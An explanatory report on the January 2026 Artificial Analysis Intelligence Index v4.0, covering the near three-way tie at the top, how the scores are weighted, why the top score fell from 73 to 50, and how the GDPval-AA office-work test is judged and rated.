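# Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.0 and the three-way tie at the top, January 2026

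## The January 2026 release and the three leading models

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores large language models from 0 to 100. These models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Artificial Analysis, a testing company in San Francisco, gives every model the same tests and averages the results. Software developers and corporate buyers consult the ranking when they choose a model.

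Version 4.0 came out on Monday 5 January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took first place with 50 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 48. The Decoder covered the release under the headline *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. The top score under the previous version was 73. It fell because Artificial Analysis replaced three tests that were easy for the best models with three that were hard for them.

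### Artificial Analysis and its claim to independence

Artificial Analysis began as a side project. In 2023 Micah Hill-Smith, a former McKinsey consultant, was building an AI assistant for legal research and kept needing to know which model was good enough for each step and what it cost. He and George Cameron, who had worked in strategy consulting, published their comparisons on a website in January 2024. They described the company's origins in *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a Latent Space podcast interview from just before version 4.0, when the company had a little over 20 staff.

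Artificial Analysis ran the tests itself from the start because the AI companies' own figures were not comparable. Hill-Smith's example was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an earlier Google model. Google wanted a higher score than GPT-4's on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and got it by showing its model 32 worked examples for each topic. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions and no examples. Its work now also covers the speed and price of the services that host models, the chips that models run on, and image, video and speech systems. By August 2026, the company reported having tested more than 500 models, according to AI Engineer's *Artificial Analysis* (2026).

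The Artificial Analysis website is free. The company makes its money from businesses, which subscribe to reports, data and advice at prices that started at $3,000 a quarter in early 2026, and from AI companies, which pay for private testing of their products. Its year-end report for 2025 also advertises "AI Launch Support", a package of performance figures, brand assets and "independent validation" for a new release. A company whose model is on the public leaderboard can therefore also be a paying client.

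Artificial Analysis lists eight backers. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross provided seed funding through their start-up programme, AI Grant. The others include Andrew Ng, the machine-learning researcher and teacher; Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face; Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel; and Shawn Wang, who goes by swyx. Two of the most informative accounts of the index come from outlets with a financial tie to the company through these backers. Wang hosts Latent Space, and Ng founded the company behind The Batch, a newsletter that covered version 4.0 in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* and disclosed his investment there.

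The founders base their case for independence on a rule that "no one pays to be on the website" and on what they call a mystery shopper policy. An AI company sometimes gives Artificial Analysis private access to a model, which could be better than the version the public gets. Artificial Analysis therefore opens accounts under other names and repeats its tests on the ordinary service. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that no AI company had objected, because each wants assurance that its rivals cannot cheat either.

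That check addresses model swapping, but not subtler ways a tester can come to favour its clients, especially through the choice of what to test. Artificial Analysis has formed more partnerships since the release. In September it launched a cybersecurity index with IBM, NVIDIA, Vercel and Collinear AI (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and in November it partnered with Google DeepMind to release a test of office work with complex visual files (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Hill-Smith had said in the interview that such arrangements call for care and disclosure. These partnerships are not evidence that anyone altered a score. But when three models are two points apart, the selection of tests could easily determine their order, and readers have to either trust that selection or examine it test by test.

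Many people take the index on trust. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, the *Financial Times*, *The Economist* and the US Federal Reserve among those who have publicly cited its work. Sebastian Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher, shows the index beside each model in his online gallery as a performance reference. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, reports the scores of new models as they appear.

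### What the tests involve

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GPQA Diamond, one of the ten in version 4.0, consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and is scored by the percentage a model gets right. A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number. Version 4.0 gives equal weight to four categories (Agents, Coding, Scientific Reasoning and General), so a model that scores 60, 40, 55 and 45 in them gets the same overall score, 50, as a model that scores 50 in all four, although a buyer might have good reason to prefer one of them. Hill-Smith calls the index the best single number for how smart a model is, but concedes that it leaves a lot out.

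Models can answer the same question differently each time, so many benchmarks use pass@1, the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single attempt, averaged over repeated attempts. Suppose a model tries each of 100 questions five times. If 300 of the 500 attempts are correct, its pass@1 is 60%. A question it gets right only once in five attempts earns only a fifth of the credit.

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 96.68%, according to The Batch, too small a difference to choose between them. Artificial Analysis dropped AIME from version 4.0, along with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and the programming test LiveCodeBench. IFBench, a test of following instructions, was among the ten tests in January, but Artificial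 Analysis (2026) removed it in June because it was saturated too.

High scores can also result from contamination, which means that a test's questions or answers were in the model's training data. If that data included a web page with the AIME solutions, the model might reproduce an answer without doing any mathematics. Test makers can guard against this by keeping questions secret. Artificial Analysis published only a tenth of the questions in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that was new to the index. Hill-Smith considers it a bigger problem that once a test attracts wide attention, AI companies legitimately work on the skill it measures, such as competition mathematics, and scores rise faster than general ability. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent this.

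Some of the tests require the model to act as an agent, working in steps with tools until it has finished a task. In GDPval-AA, which is also new to the index, the model might receive a written brief and a spreadsheet and have up to 100 turns to produce a finished slide deck. It runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools and instructions and records what it does. Artificial Analysis wrote the harness for GDPval-AA, called Stirrup. The choice of harness affects the result. Cameron said that Claude Opus 4.5 did better on these tasks inside Stirrup than inside Anthropic's own web chatbot.

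A slide deck has no answer key, so an LLM judge, a language model that grades the work of others, marks it. In GDPval-AA the judge was Gemini 3 Pro, which compared two models' files for the same task and picked the better one or called a tie. Gemini 3 Pro is a Google model, and it was also being tested, on tasks that OpenAI had written. The founders told Latent Space that they had checked the judge's choices against human preferences and found no favouritism towards its own work. Cameron added that Gemini 3 Pro did not do especially well on the test, but this is weak evidence because a judge can favour its own work and still place low.

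### The three models

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and in early January it still led many of the rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. OpenAI and Anthropic quickly responded with releases of their own. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, which scored 80.9% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software engineering. VentureBeat reported that it had retaken the lead in coding from Google and OpenAI.

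OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had by then declared a "code red". On 1 December he told staff to postpone plans for advertising in ChatGPT and concentrate on better models, according to The Batch's *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 later that month and promoted it for professional work such as spreadsheets, presentations and code. The company's executives denied rushing it. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) called its performance "spiky", with leading scores on several demanding reasoning tests and lower scores on some other popular ones.

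The scores of 50, 49 and 48 are for particular settings of these models. The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. GPT-5.2 has five levels, named none, low, medium, high and xhigh. On a hard physics problem, it answers almost immediately at the lowest level but may generate a long stretch of working first at the highest. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5.2 at xhigh, Gemini 3 Pro Preview at high, and Claude Opus 4.5 with its reasoning mode switched on, so a customer who used GPT-5.2 at medium was not using the configuration that scored 50. These labels are the makers' own and may not represent similar amounts of work.

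All three models are closed, meaning that customers can use them only through a company's apps or paid APIs. A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it on their own machines. The highest-scoring model with open weights was GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 42 points. Models with open weights are not always open source, because some licences carry restrictions. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, required very large companies to negotiate separate terms.

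### How the press read the result

VentureBeat published the fullest report, which focused more on the tests than on the ranking. It presented version 4.0 as a move from exam questions to paid work. Most of the reactions it found on X were favourable. One commenter welcomed the practical tasks, and another predicted that the next wave of models would surpass all the current ones.

The Batch liked the harder tests but complained that the new suite "still doesn't differentiate models enough to break up the pack". It said the leaders were nearly tied except in a few areas, such as hallucination (giving false answers with confidence) and document creation. It also gave GPT-5.2 a score of 51, one point above the launch figure, when only two points separated first place from third.

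Others went further. TokenRing's *The Great Convergence* (2026), a syndicated article, announced a "frontier plateau" and a "statistical tie", the first in the history of the index. It also gave the release date as 8 January, the date of the article itself, and that date has since appeared elsewhere. Two days later, *AIモデル戦争の終焉と「フロンティア・プラトー」の時代* (2026), from the Japanese podcast AIがAIのニュースを語る番組, said that the simple race for performance was over. Its reading list includes the TokenRing article and the VentureBeat report. It dates the VentureBeat report to 6 January, a Tuesday, which fits VentureBeat's statement that the release came "on Monday".

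The three-way tie is weak evidence of a plateau. The top models were already close in December, when GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the same score on the previous version of the index and Claude Opus 4.5 was three points behind. Scores from a single date also cannot show whether progress has plateaued, since three companies can be level while all of them are improving fast.

Artificial Analysis was more careful in its year-end report, which used version 4.0. It wrote that OpenAI had begun and ended 2025 with the most capable model, but that OpenAI's lead was "narrower than ever". Even in this report, the slides disagree about which companies are at the front. One names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and another replaces Google with Elon Musk's xAI.

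Artificial Analysis saw a narrow lead where much of the coverage saw a tie. The three companies' models were within two points of each other. Artificial Analysis estimates the margin of error at under one point either way, which on its face would separate a score of 50 from 48 but not from 49. How meaningful even that difference is depends on what a point on the index consists of.

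## How ten test results become one score, and why the top fell from 73 to 50

A score on the index is a weighted average of test results. Artificial Analysis converts each of a model's results to a number between 0 and 100, multiplies it by the weight of that test, and adds up the products:

Index score = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + w₃ × s₃ + …

Here s₁ is the model's result on the first test, w₁ is that test's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each of the four categories in version 4.0 had a total weight of 25%, so a model that gained four points on every test in one category gained one point on the index.

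AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, contributes two scores to the index, one for accuracy and one for avoiding false answers. VentureBeat reported a weight of 6.25% for each. At that weight, a model has to get 16 more questions right in every hundred to gain one index point from accuracy.

### The weights inside the categories

Artificial Analysis updates its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* web page with each new version of the index. The page's version history lists a weight of 25% for each category in version 4.0, but not the weights of the tests within each category. Part of that split is known only for the General category, where AA-Omniscience counted for 12.5% of the index and the other two tests together counted for the remaining 12.5%. In June, Artificial Analysis published all the weights for version 4.1, but they don't apply to the January scores because the company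 had changed the category totals and several of the tests by then.

| Category | Test | Questions or tasks | Repeats | Scoring | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | 220 | 1 | An LLM judge compares two models' files; the results give an Elo rating | Part of 25% |
| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | 114 | 3 | Correct if the customer's phone service works at the end | Part of 25% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | 44 | 3 | Correct if the work passes every check for the task | Part of 25% |
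| Coding | SciCode | – | – | Correct if the program runs and gives the right results | Part of 25% |
| Scientific Reasoning | CritPt | 71 | – | Automatic check of the final answer | Part of 25% |
| Scientific Reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | – | – | An LLM compares the answer with the official one | Part of 25% |
| Scientific Reasoning | GPQA Diamond | – | – | Multiple choice, four options | Part of 25% |
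| General | AA-Omniscience | 6,000 | – | Accuracy, and 100% minus the hallucination rate | 6.25% + 6.25% |
| General | AA-LCR | – | – | An LLM compares the answer with the official one | Part of 12.5% |
| General | IFBench | 294 | 5 | Automatic check against fixed rules | Part of 12.5% |

A dash marks a figure that is unconfirmed for version 4.0. The sizes and repeats for GDPval-AA and IFBench are the current ones.

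Most of these tests produce a percentage, which can go straight into the sum. GDPval-AA produces an Elo rating, such as 1,442 for GPT-5.2 at launch, which Artificial Analysis has to convert to a scale of 0 to 100. For AA-Briefcase, an Elo-rated test that joined the index later, the company subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. A rating of 1,500 then counts as 50%, and a lead of 40 Elo points counts as two percentage points. The January formula for GDPval-AA may have used different numbers, but the divisor matters in any such formula. Dividing by 1,000 instead of 2,000, for example, would make the same lead count twice as much. The company also freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so that new competitors don't shift the scores of models already there.

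AA-Omniscience has its own headline score, which runs from −100 to 100 and takes off a point for each wrong answer. The index instead uses accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, which has some odd effects. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, so it earned 6.25% of 54 plus 6.25% of 12 (100 minus 88), or 4.1 index points. Claude Opus 4.5, with an accuracy of 43% and a hallucination rate of 58%, earned 5.3. A model that replied "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions would have an accuracy and a hallucination rate of zero, so it would earn 6.25 points, more than either of them.

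AA-Omniscience added 1.2 points more to Claude's score than to Gemini's, which is slightly larger than the gap between their overall scores of 49 and 48. The two were about level on the other tests, with 43.7 points for Claude and 43.9 for Gemini, and rounding in the published scores could reverse that order.

### Whether one number makes sense

Averaging results from physics problems and slide decks is arbitrary for some purposes, but it has a statistical defence, because models good at one of these tests tend to be good at the others. Zhu (2026) tested this in *One Capability or Many?*, using a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Some of the tests had changed by then, but the collection was similar. Of the 548 model configurations on the leaderboard, 96 had results on all twelve of the tests that Zhu studied. Every pair of tests had a positive correlation, and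 the average was 0.79, where 1 would mean that two tests rank the models identically. A single underlying dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in scores.

Part of that pattern arises because newer models tend to be better at everything. Release date explained about half of the variation along the main dimension. Zhu also checked whether four tests modelled on paid work and tool use, including GDPval, measured something separate from the academic tests. By the rule Zhu had set in advance, they didn't. But when Zhu hid one test and predicted its scores from the rest, three dimensions did slightly better than one with the best-fitting statistical methods, while one dimension did better with methods based on decision trees. So a single index loses some information, but probably not much.

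The exact weights hardly matter to a buyer who wants to tell strong models from weak ones. If two models are 20 points apart, almost any sensible set of weights will put them in the same order. But if the gap is only one or two points, the order can depend on the weights, as the AA-Omniscience figures show.

### The common test conditions

Every model gets the same English instructions, with no worked examples, and version 4.0 used text only. In a multiple-choice test such as GPQA Diamond, the model must end its reply with a line such as "Answer: A", which a script looks for. If the line is missing, the script tries eight other patterns, such as "answer is B", so that a correct answer isn't marked wrong because of its formatting. The script uses the last match in case the model changed its answer partway through the reply.

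Open answers need a different method because "one half" and "0.5" are both right. A second language model checks whether the reply means the same thing as the official answer. Until August 2026, that model was GPT-4o for Humanity's Last Exam and Qwen3 235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, for AA-LCR. This meant an OpenAI model was marking exam answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. That is less worrying than using a model to pick the better of two slide decks, because the marking is based on an official answer.

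Artificial Analysis also publishes its general settings. The current ones are for version 5.0.1, and those of January may have differed in detail:

- Temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, is 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value.
- Ordinary models can produce up to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. Reasoning models can produce as many as their developer allows.
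- If a request fails for technical reasons, the system retries it up to 30 times, and then a person reviews it. The company doesn't publish results that persistent failures have distorted. If every available service blocks a question, however, the model may lose the credit for it.

Under the rule on length, the models answer the same questions but generate different amounts of text. According to The Decoder, one run of the version 4.0 tests cost $2,322 with first-placed GPT-5.2, $1,510 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $988 with third-placed Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These costs are only a rough guide to how much text each model generated, because the models' prices also differ.

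For most of the tests, the result is pass@1, the share of correct attempts across all repeats. Terminal-Bench Hard has 44 tasks with three repeats, or 132 attempts, so each attempt is worth about 0.8 points on that test. Even if it had made up the whole Coding category, one lucky attempt could have moved the index by only 0.2 points. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that the company runs each new test a very large number of times during development to find out how many repeats a stable index needs. Repeats are expensive, and George Cameron said in the same interview that the published cost of running the index assumed only one repeat.

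Hill-Smith also said that scores would not drift within a version, but Artificial Analysis made several changes between January and June while keeping the version number at 4.0. It replaced the model that marks AA-Omniscience and the one that judges GDPval-AA, because the old models were being withdrawn. It also updated the GDPval-AA ratings used in the index, after a revision to deal with rare software failures during the test. Such a change might explain why some reports give GPT-5.2 a score of 51 and others 50, but the version history doesn't date the changes, so it's hard to be sure.

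### Versions 1.0 to 3.0

The first index appeared with the website in January 2024 and was called the Quality Index for a time. Hill-Smith recalled question-and-answer tests such as MMLU and GPQA, along with HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short Python functions. All of the company's testing then cost a few hundred dollars, less than a single run of one leading model cost two years later. He told Latent Space that version 1 would be "completely saturated right now" and that even fairly small models could solve most of it.

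| Version | In use | Tests added | Tests removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.3 | January 2024 – 10 February 2025 | | |
| 2.0 | 11 February – 4 August 2025 | | |
| 2.1 | 5–6 August 2025 | IFBench, AIME 2025 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 |
| 2.2 | 6 August – 1 September 2025 | AA-LCR | |
| 3.0 | 2 September – December 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | |

Mathematics tests stayed in the index for the shortest time. In August 2025 the index dropped MATH-500, a set of 500 school competition problems, and the 2024 edition of AIME, a harder competition. The 2025 edition of AIME replaced both and lasted five months. Nothing replaced it in January, so version 4.0 had no test devoted to mathematics, although Humanity's Last Exam includes mathematics among its many subjects.

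Version 3.0 was the first to include tests of agents. It had ten tests, and version 4.0 kept seven of them. In December, the news site Aigazine reported version 3.0's final standings. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 at xhigh effort had 73 points each, Claude Opus 4.5 had 70, and GPT-5.2 at medium effort had 67. GPT-5.2 therefore scored six points higher at xhigh than at medium, twice the gap between Claude and the two leaders.

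### MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench

MMLU-Pro covers a wide range of academic subjects. Each question has ten possible answers, so guessing scores about 10%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 90.1%, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* in The Batch. That leaves less than ten points for improvement, and perhaps less in practice, since large question sets usually contain some mistakes.

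The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. It has two papers of 15 problems each, and every answer is a whole number below 1,000. Artificial Analysis gave each model all 30 problems ten times. A program checked the answers, and a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, checked those the program couldn't settle.

With 300 attempts, every score must be a multiple of a third of a percentage point. The 96.88% that The Batch reported for GPT-5.2 isn't, so it probably came from another tester. Either way, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview both missed about one problem in thirty.

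LiveCodeBench takes its programming problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, websites where people practise and compete at coding. The model receives a problem description, sometimes with a few lines of code to build on, and replies with a complete Python program. It can't run the program to find and fix errors, as it could in Terminal-Bench Hard. The Batch counted LiveCodeBench among the saturated tests but gave no scores for it.

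All three tests consist of short, self-contained problems with one checkable result, so they are cheap to run and their results are easy to compare. It is also easy to train models for them, and The Batch suspected developers of doing so, perhaps unintentionally.

Removing them was reasonable on statistical grounds alone. If AIME counted for 10% of the index, it added about 9.7 points to the scores of both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and the amounts it added differed by only 0.02 points.

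### The fall as a sum

We can reconstruct most of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's fall if we assume that each of the ten tests in version 3.0 counted for 10% of the score. MMLU-Pro then contributed 9.0 points and AIME 9.7. LiveCodeBench contributed another 9.0 if the model scored 90% on it, which is a guess. On these assumptions, the three tests supplied nearly 28 of the 73 points.

That leaves about 45 of a possible 70 points from the seven tests that stayed, an average of 65%. So if Artificial Analysis had removed the three easy tests and added nothing, Gemini's score would have dropped from 73 to about 65. The assumption of equal weights doesn't matter very much. If the three tests had made up 20% of the total weight, the average on the others would have been 68%, and at 40% it would have been 60%.

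The remaining points come from the replacement tests. Gemini scored 9.1% on CritPt, the set of physics problems. At a weight of 10%, that adds 0.9 points, compared with 9.7 from AIME. Gemini's average across the two halves of AA-Omniscience is 33%, which adds 3.3 points and brings the total to 49.5 before GDPval-AA is counted. If Gemini's Elo rating converted to, say, 40%, the total would be 53.5.

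Gemini's actual score was 48, so the new weights must have taken off a few more points. The known weights are consistent with this. AA-Omniscience, on which Gemini did poorly, counted for 12.5% rather than an equal share of 10%. The combined weight of AA-LCR and IFBench fell from 20% to 12.5%, while that of the two remaining coding tests rose from 20% to 25%. The rest of the effect depends on how version 4.0 divided its other categories.

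Only part of the same sum can be calculated for GPT-5.2 from the published results. It had the best CritPt score, 11.6%, but even if CritPt had made up the entire Scientific Reasoning category, it would have added at most 2.9 points.

None of this required any model to get worse. The names and settings were the same in December and January, and Gemini could still answer nine out of ten MMLU-Pro questions on the day its index score fell by 25 points. But the three models did not fall by the same amount:

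| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 73 | 50 | −23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | −21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (high) | 73 | 48 | −25 |

Claude went from three points behind Gemini to one point ahead entirely because the tests and weights changed, while both models stayed the same. AA-Omniscience accounts for a good part of that four-point swing, since Claude was less willing to guess and the old index gave no credit for that.

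The spread among the three also shrank, from three points to two, even though removing tests on which all models score about the same should widen the gaps by giving more weight to the tests that separate them. The three models were good at different things. Gemini answered more factual questions correctly, Claude gave fewer made-up answers, and GPT-5.2 did best on the physics problems and the office work, so much of the extra separation cancelled out in the average.

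Hill-Smith had told Latent Space in advance that each new version resets the scale and that scores from different versions are not compatible. Readers therefore need old and new models scored on the same version to tell whether models have improved. A score means little without its version number, since 50 was the top score in January but would have been mediocre a month before.

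## The agent tests: office work and customer support

The Agents category of version 4.0 contained two tests, GDPval-AA for office work and τ²-Bench Telecom for customer support. GDPval-AA separated the three leading models much more than the overall index did. Based on the ratings in early March, GPT-5.2 would beat Gemini 3 Pro Preview on about four out of five tasks.

### OpenAI's GDPval

GDPval-AA reuses tasks that OpenAI published in 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes how the company chose and graded them. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP: real estate, government, manufacturing, professional services, healthcare, finance, retail, wholesale and information. Within each sector, it picked the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion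 a year.

OpenAI then hired people from those occupations to write the tasks. They had 14 years of experience on average, and the company accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the expert's finished work. At least three reviewers checked every task. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five for each occupation. An expert needs nearly seven hours for a typical published task.

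Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page reproduces the full text of a public task in which an audio technician on tour with a band has to draw a one-page stage plan for the venues, as a PDF. The brief describes what five musicians need. The drummer sings, for example, and wants a loudspeaker diagonally in front at about ten o'clock that plays both of the other vocalists. The plan must show every amplifier, microphone and monitor as an icon, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top. A grader can check some of this against the brief, such as the position of the drummer's loudspeaker, but has to judge whether a stagehand could read the plan at a glance.

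For that reason OpenAI had other experts from the same occupation grade the work instead of using an answer key. These graders saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they ranked. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did best of the seven models in the paper. Graders rated its work better than or as good as the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. They particularly liked its layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy.

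The experts often disagreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues score a comparison as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They define the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Average agreement among humans was 71%, but a grader who called every comparison a tie would reach at least 50%.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the human experts 66% of the time. The company still recommended human graders, and it excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the automated grader couldn't grade them reliably. Artificial Analysis wanted to test hundreds of models, so hour-long expert comparisons were impractical.

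### How Stirrup runs a task

In GDPval-AA, each model works on the 220 tasks inside the Stirrup harness. For each task, Stirrup starts a sandbox, an isolated Linux computer that holds the task's files and a large collection of software for handling documents, images and data. According to Artificial Analysis, the model in the current version can run commands, search the web, open web pages and look at images, and it has a separate tool for submitting its files. If it never uses the submission tool, it fails the task, however good the files are.

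For the stage plan, a model might search for icons, write a short program that draws the stage, convert the drawing to a PDF and view the page to check for overlapping labels. Each message from the model, with any tool calls it contains, counts as one turn. In the current version, once a model has filled more than 70% of its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), it has to summarise its progress and continue from the summary.

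OpenAI's experiments show that a model's results can depend heavily on its instructions. GPT-5 often handed in files with obvious formatting errors, including black squares in more than half of its PDFs. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting, the black squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions, which is fair in one sense, but a developer could probably get better results from its own model with instructions written for it.

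The company also tested several consumer chatbots on the same tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, as it stood on 6 March 2026, has ratings for both:

| Model | Rating in Stirrup | Rating in its maker's chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | 1,400 | 1,319 | 81 |
| GPT-5.1 (high in Stirrup) | 1,235 | 1,149 | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (high in Stirrup) | 1,201 | 972 | 229 |
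| Grok 4 | 988 | 882 | 106 |

All four did worse in the chatbot than in Stirrup, and Gemini did far worse. The settings may not match, since a subscriber can't choose them as freely as a developer can. Still, a buyer whose staff will use Gemini through Google's app doesn't learn much from its Stirrup rating.

### From comparisons to an Elo rating

When two models have finished the same task, the judge receives the request, the attached files and both submissions, labelled A and B at random instead of by model name. Software converts documents into text and page images for the judge, which then picks a winner or calls a tie.

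Artificial Analysis doesn't compare every pair of models on every task. In the current version, it first spreads a new model's comparisons evenly over tasks and opponents to get a rough rating. It then mostly pairs the model with others of similar strength, because very uneven matches have predictable results and add little information.

The results determine the Elo ratings. The system comes from chess, and the expected share of wins for model A against model B is:

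P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings, and a tie counts as half a win. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* gave the launch ratings as 1,442 for GPT-5.2 and 1,403 for Claude Opus 4.5. The difference is 39 points, and 10^(−39/400) is about 0.80, so GPT-5.2's expected share of wins is 1 / 1.80, or 56%. Over 220 tasks, that is about 122 wins to 98.

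The 1,403 was for Claude Opus 4.5 without reasoning, but the index score of 49 was for the model with reasoning. Reasoning made little difference to Claude on the March leaderboard, where it scored 1,416 without reasoning and 1,400 with it, a gap well within the margin of error. GPT-5.2 did improve with more reasoning, from 1,235 without it to 1,417 at medium effort and 1,462 at xhigh.

Artificial Analysis calculates all the ratings together, rather than adjusting them after each game or tournament as chess federations do. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to find the ratings that make the recorded results most probable. Only differences between ratings affect the formula, so Artificial Analysis has to fix one rating. On the March leaderboard, it set GPT-5.1 without reasoning at 1,000.

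The leaderboard also gives 95% margins of error, which were about 32 points down and 36 points up for GPT-5.2 and similar for Claude. If the margins were the same size in January and the errors were independent, the margin of error on the gap between the two models was about 45 points, more than the 39-point gap itself. By March the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude with reasoning had grown to 62 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. However, each model attempts each task only once, so the margins may understate the role of luck.

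Gemini 3 Pro Preview was far behind both. Its March rating of 1,201 was 261 points below GPT-5.2's and 199 below Claude's, so it would be expected to beat GPT-5.2 18% of the time and Claude 24% of the time.

### Conversion to the index scale

Version 2 of the test arrived in June. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* gives its conversion as clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000), the same rule that Artificial Analysis uses for AA-Briefcase. "Clamp" means that results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. A model needs a rating of 2,500 for full marks.

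The company's version history doesn't record the rule used in January. Two models on the March leaderboard, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale and Molmo2-8B, have ratings of exactly 500 with no margin of error, so the company probably assigned them that number. This is weak evidence that the January rule also treated 500 as zero. If the whole formula was already in use, the launch ratings of 1,442 and 1,403 would have become 47.1% and 45.2%. With the March ratings, Gemini would have had 35.1%.

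The conversion makes large differences look small. GPT-5.2 would beat Gemini in 82% of comparisons, yet the formula puts them only 13 percentage points apart. We can't determine from the tasks or the results whether 2,000 is the right divisor.

### Ratings that move

GPT-5.2's rating was 1,442 at launch. A few weeks later *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gave it as 1,428, and on 6 March it was 1,462. The model had not changed, and its office work was also the same unless the company reran the tasks. The method calculates all ratings together, so comparisons with each new model can raise or lower older ratings.

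Freezing each model's rating on entry keeps the index stable but makes the ratings somewhat less consistent. A model that joined in March has a rating from March's pool of opponents, while GPT-5.2 kept one from an earlier pool. On the later conversion scale, the 14-point drop from 1,442 to 1,428 would lower the score on this test by 0.7 percentage points, so ordinary drift of this size has little effect on the index.

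A sandbox crash that a model didn't cause can destroy its work, and a judge who sees only the remaining files will mark it down. Artificial Analysis made the test more robust to such failures and was right to update the ratings in the index afterward. But a "frozen" score from January may not match one from May, even though both are labelled version 4.0.

### A judge that was also a contestant

The founders checked Gemini 3 Pro, the January judge, for favouritism towards its own work and found none. OpenAI's experience gives some reason to keep checking. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5 grader agreed less with human experts when assessing strong OpenAI models, and they linked this to earlier research in which language models favoured their own answers. Part of the drop occurred because good work is harder to tell apart from the human version, and the experts also agreed less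 with each other about strong models. But the gap between the grader's agreement with the experts and the experts' agreement with each other was largest for OpenAI's models.

Suppose such a bias accounted for four percentage points of Gemini's 24% expected wins against Claude, and a neutral judge would have given it 20%. Gemini's rating would then be about 40 points too high, or two percentage points on the later conversion scale. Even if GDPval-AA had made up the whole Agents category, the bias would have added only half a point to Gemini's index score, and Gemini still came third.

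A judge's preferences can also affect the order of the other models. The human experts preferred Claude's layouts and GPT-5's accuracy. If Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 kept those strengths, a judge that gave more weight to appearance would have helped Opus 4.5, and one that checked the arithmetic would have helped GPT-5.2. More comparisons would reduce random errors but not the effect of a consistent preference for one style.

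The model that later replaced it as judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was also one of those being tested.

### Version 2

Artificial Analysis changed most of this in June 2026, when it released GDPval-AA v2 with version 4.1 of the index. A smaller revision followed in September.

| | January 2026 (v1) | June 2026 (v2) | September 2026 (v2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 3 Pro, later Gemini 3.1 Pro | One of three models for each comparison | One of three models for each comparison |
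| Fixed point of the scale | GPT-5.1 without reasoning at 1,000 | Human experts at 1,000 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) at 1,600 |
| Turn limit | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| Model can give up early | No | Yes | Yes |

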